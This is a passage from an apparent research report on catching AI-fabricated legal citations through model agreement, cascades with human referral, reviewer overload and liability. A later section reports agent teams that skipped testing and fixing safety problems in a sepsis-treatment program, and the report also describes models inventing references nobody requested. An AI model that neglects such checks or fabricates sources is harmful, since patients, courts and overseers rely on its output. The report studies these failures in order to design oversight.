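It takes less work to ask several models for references and keep those that more than one of them gives. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched three databases for the 69,557 citations they gave. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave matched a real publication. The share rose to 87.4% for titles that two models gave and 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. The filter works because a model can invent so many different titles that two models rarely invent the same one.

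Those figures overstate the improvement. The 16.5% applies only to titles that no other model gave, whereas 58% of all citations matched a real publication. Naser also counted near matches as hallucinations, but a follow-up check found that 71 of 75 were real. Counting near matches as real lowers the models' hallucination rates from 11–57% to 9–24%.

Naser also reports that the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers when none were requested, and concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But the prompts for those answers included an instruction not to cite papers, so the result shows only that the models followed it. Maxim Topaz's editing tool added a fake reference he had not requested, which suggests that fabrication can happen without a request.

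The study's third tool is a classifier that scores a citation from its text alone, using clues such as the number of authors and the year. For example, 22% of the verified citations contained "et al.", compared with 5% of those counted as hallucinated. The classifier ranked a hallucinated citation as more suspicious than a verified one 88% of the time, or 83% on average for models it had not been trained on. This is accurate enough to decide which citations to look up first. But its training labels counted near matches as fake, so it may partly be detecting badly copied references to real papers.

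Agreement between models has other blind spots:

- Several models can name the same real case and all misdescribe it.
- A famous fake, such as the *Varghese* decision from *Mata*, could turn up in several models' answers because so many articles discuss it.
- A genuine but obscure source may appear in only one model's answer, and the filter would throw it out.

Agreement is also much less useful when a question has only a few possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Judging whether a case supports a claim is more like answering a multiple-choice question than inventing a title. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates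 Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model, then to a person

A cascade gives every question to a cheap model first and passes on only the doubtful ones. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built one with three levels. A small model answers, and a model eight times its size estimates how likely the answer is to be right, which costs less than having the larger model write its own answer. If the estimate is too low, the larger model answers the question itself. If the system is still too uncertain, it refers the question to a human expert.

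They set the thresholds to keep this total low:

R = P(wrong answer released) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(referral)

The two λs (lambdas) set how much computing and referrals count compared with an error. Fanconi and van der Schaar set λ_a at 0.1, so a referral counts as a tenth of an error. If the expert is always right and computing counts for nothing, the system should refer any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a firm's review of a citation costs $50 and the brief has $10,000 at stake, λ_a would be 0.005, and the firm should refer any citation with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

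The researchers measured computation as model size multiplied by the amount of text the model handled, counting text it wrote five times as heavily as text it read. They compared the cascade with using the larger model for every question.

| Questions | Extra accuracy per unit of extra computing, compared with always using the larger model |
|---|---|
| Easy school science | 118% more |
| Harder school science | 38% more |
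| US medical exams | 6% more (within the margin of error) |
| Indian medical exams | 4% less (within the margin of error) |

The cascade gave no clear benefit on the medical questions, where the confidence estimates were poor. The experiment only simulated referrals to human experts and assumed that they answered correctly. The models were tiny by current standards, so newer ones may not show gains of the same size.

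Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that a cascade of two models was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than a single model, but allowing more than two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons. A deployer could therefore use one cheap model and one strong one, and spend the rest of its budget on people.

### When there are too many flags

Errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the citation test, where a quarter of the citations were wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false, and the two systems catch errors and raise false alarms at about the same rates as in that test.

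| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| False citations caught, out of 20 | 17 | 13 |
| False alarms | About 300 | About 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 21% |
| Time to clear the flags, at 10 minutes each | 53 hours | About 10 hours |

Even 53 hours is less than a third of the time needed to check all 1,000 citations by hand. Whether GPT-5's extra catches are worth the extra work depends on how much a missed error would cost. Clearing its additional flags costs about $12,700 at $50 per flag. If missed, the four additional errors it catches would cost $40,000 in court briefs but only $80 in internal notes.

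This assumes that the lawyer examines the three-hundredth flag as carefully as the first, which is unlikely when 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They objected to only 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings, and rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. If lawyers caught the same share of the errors that GPT-5 flagged, they would remove fewer than 8 of the 20 false citations.

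*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes a formality once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. To prevent this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the organization would have to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers.

Showing reviewers the most suspicious items first also helps. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested this on peer-review comments, 4.8% of which contained a factual error. Roughly 10–14% of the comments it flagged contained an error, two to three times the rate for random picks. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper was enough to find an error in 40% of the papers that had one. Checking a fixed number of comments per paper keeps the workload predictable, but it missed most of the papers with errors.

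### Does automatic triage replace classification?

A deployer would make a serious mistake if it relied on a system to sort requests by stakes instead of classifying uses in advance. The best probe in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues missed more than half of the high-stakes requests when false alarms had to be rare. A law firm that used such a probe in place of its check at the filing step could leave many of its court citations unchecked.

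Advance classification covers only the uses that somebody foresaw. A company may approve an assistant for marketing and never learn that an employee is asking it about drug doses. Triage can catch such a request even if nobody planned for it. This is a good reason to use both, with a fixed rule for every court filing, for example, and triage for unexpected requests elsewhere.

One simulation suggests how much the two together could help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modeled two ways of reviewing payments in the US food-aid program: checking only the cases an AI system flagged, or also checking some of the others. The table shows how many jurisdictions reached a target for reducing errors.

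| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 27 |
| 60% | 17 | 25 |

Ordinary review made the result less dependent on the AI system. The objection, however, is that managers might stop paying for ordinary review once they had a detector, and a simulation can't test that. Checking a random sample of unflagged items is a cheap safeguard, and it also helps estimate how many errors the detector misses.

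### Who answers for a missed flag

In court, the lawyer who signs the filing answers for a false citation, whether or not a checker flagged it. A vendor's "hallucination-free" promise did not protect one attorney from a fine, and a clean report from a citation checker would probably not be a better defense. In customer service, the Air Canada and Hamm decisions held the company responsible for what its chatbot said. A vendor's contract may entitle the buyer to compensation, but the buyer is still responsible to others.

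Responsibility is less clear when several companies' systems work together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the liability rules now taking shape assume a single agent, even though a main agent often delegates subtasks to agents from other companies. If one vendor's agent wrongly reports that a court case exists and another vendor's agent cites it in a legal brief, each vendor can blame the other.

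Someone in the organization has to be responsible for acting on flags. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, describes referral procedures that specify what triggers a referral, who receives it and how quickly they must respond. Without a named person, a flag may sit in a shared inbox until after a filing deadline.

### Agents that leave safety to one another

Teams of AI agents can also fail because no agent takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could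 not do both.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how well a team will do on another.

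Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix any problems they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the teams:

- **Reviews** did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
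- **A group chat** helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable.
- **A safety lead**, one agent with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, helped in most cases on the sepsis task.
- **A safety lead plus a written safety specification** worked most reliably, although on the news task one model's teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

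A citation checker could have the same weakness if one agent extracts the citations, another looks them up, and a third edits the brief. Each could finish its own part without anyone checking the final document. The firm could make one agent responsible for the whole brief and let it block the release. Whether this would catch more false citations is unknown, because the study used only Claude models and measured how teams balanced safety against other goals, not whether their statements were true.

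### Evidence from real use

Courts and law firms are already using or buying AI tools for drafting and checking legal documents, but published accounts include little information about results. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that about six civil judges in Los Angeles are trying software that summarizes motions and drafts tentative rulings. It gives no error rates. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a commercial brief checker. Its maker's chief executive says it performs at least as well as the leading products. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces another checker, and the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free ones, according to Hicks.

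None of these accounts shows whether using such a tool reduces the number of false statements that reach judges, customers or patients. The closest evidence comes from running checkers on real documents. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). It also caught 60% of the errors researchers planted in a separate test. In the briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten typing errors that the original lawyers had missed. These results show that checkers find real errors, but they don't show how busy employees respond to the flags.

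*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing reviewers by slipping known errors into the work they approve and counting how many they catch. A law firm could plant a few false citations in drafts each month, as long as somebody keeps a list of them and removes them before filing.
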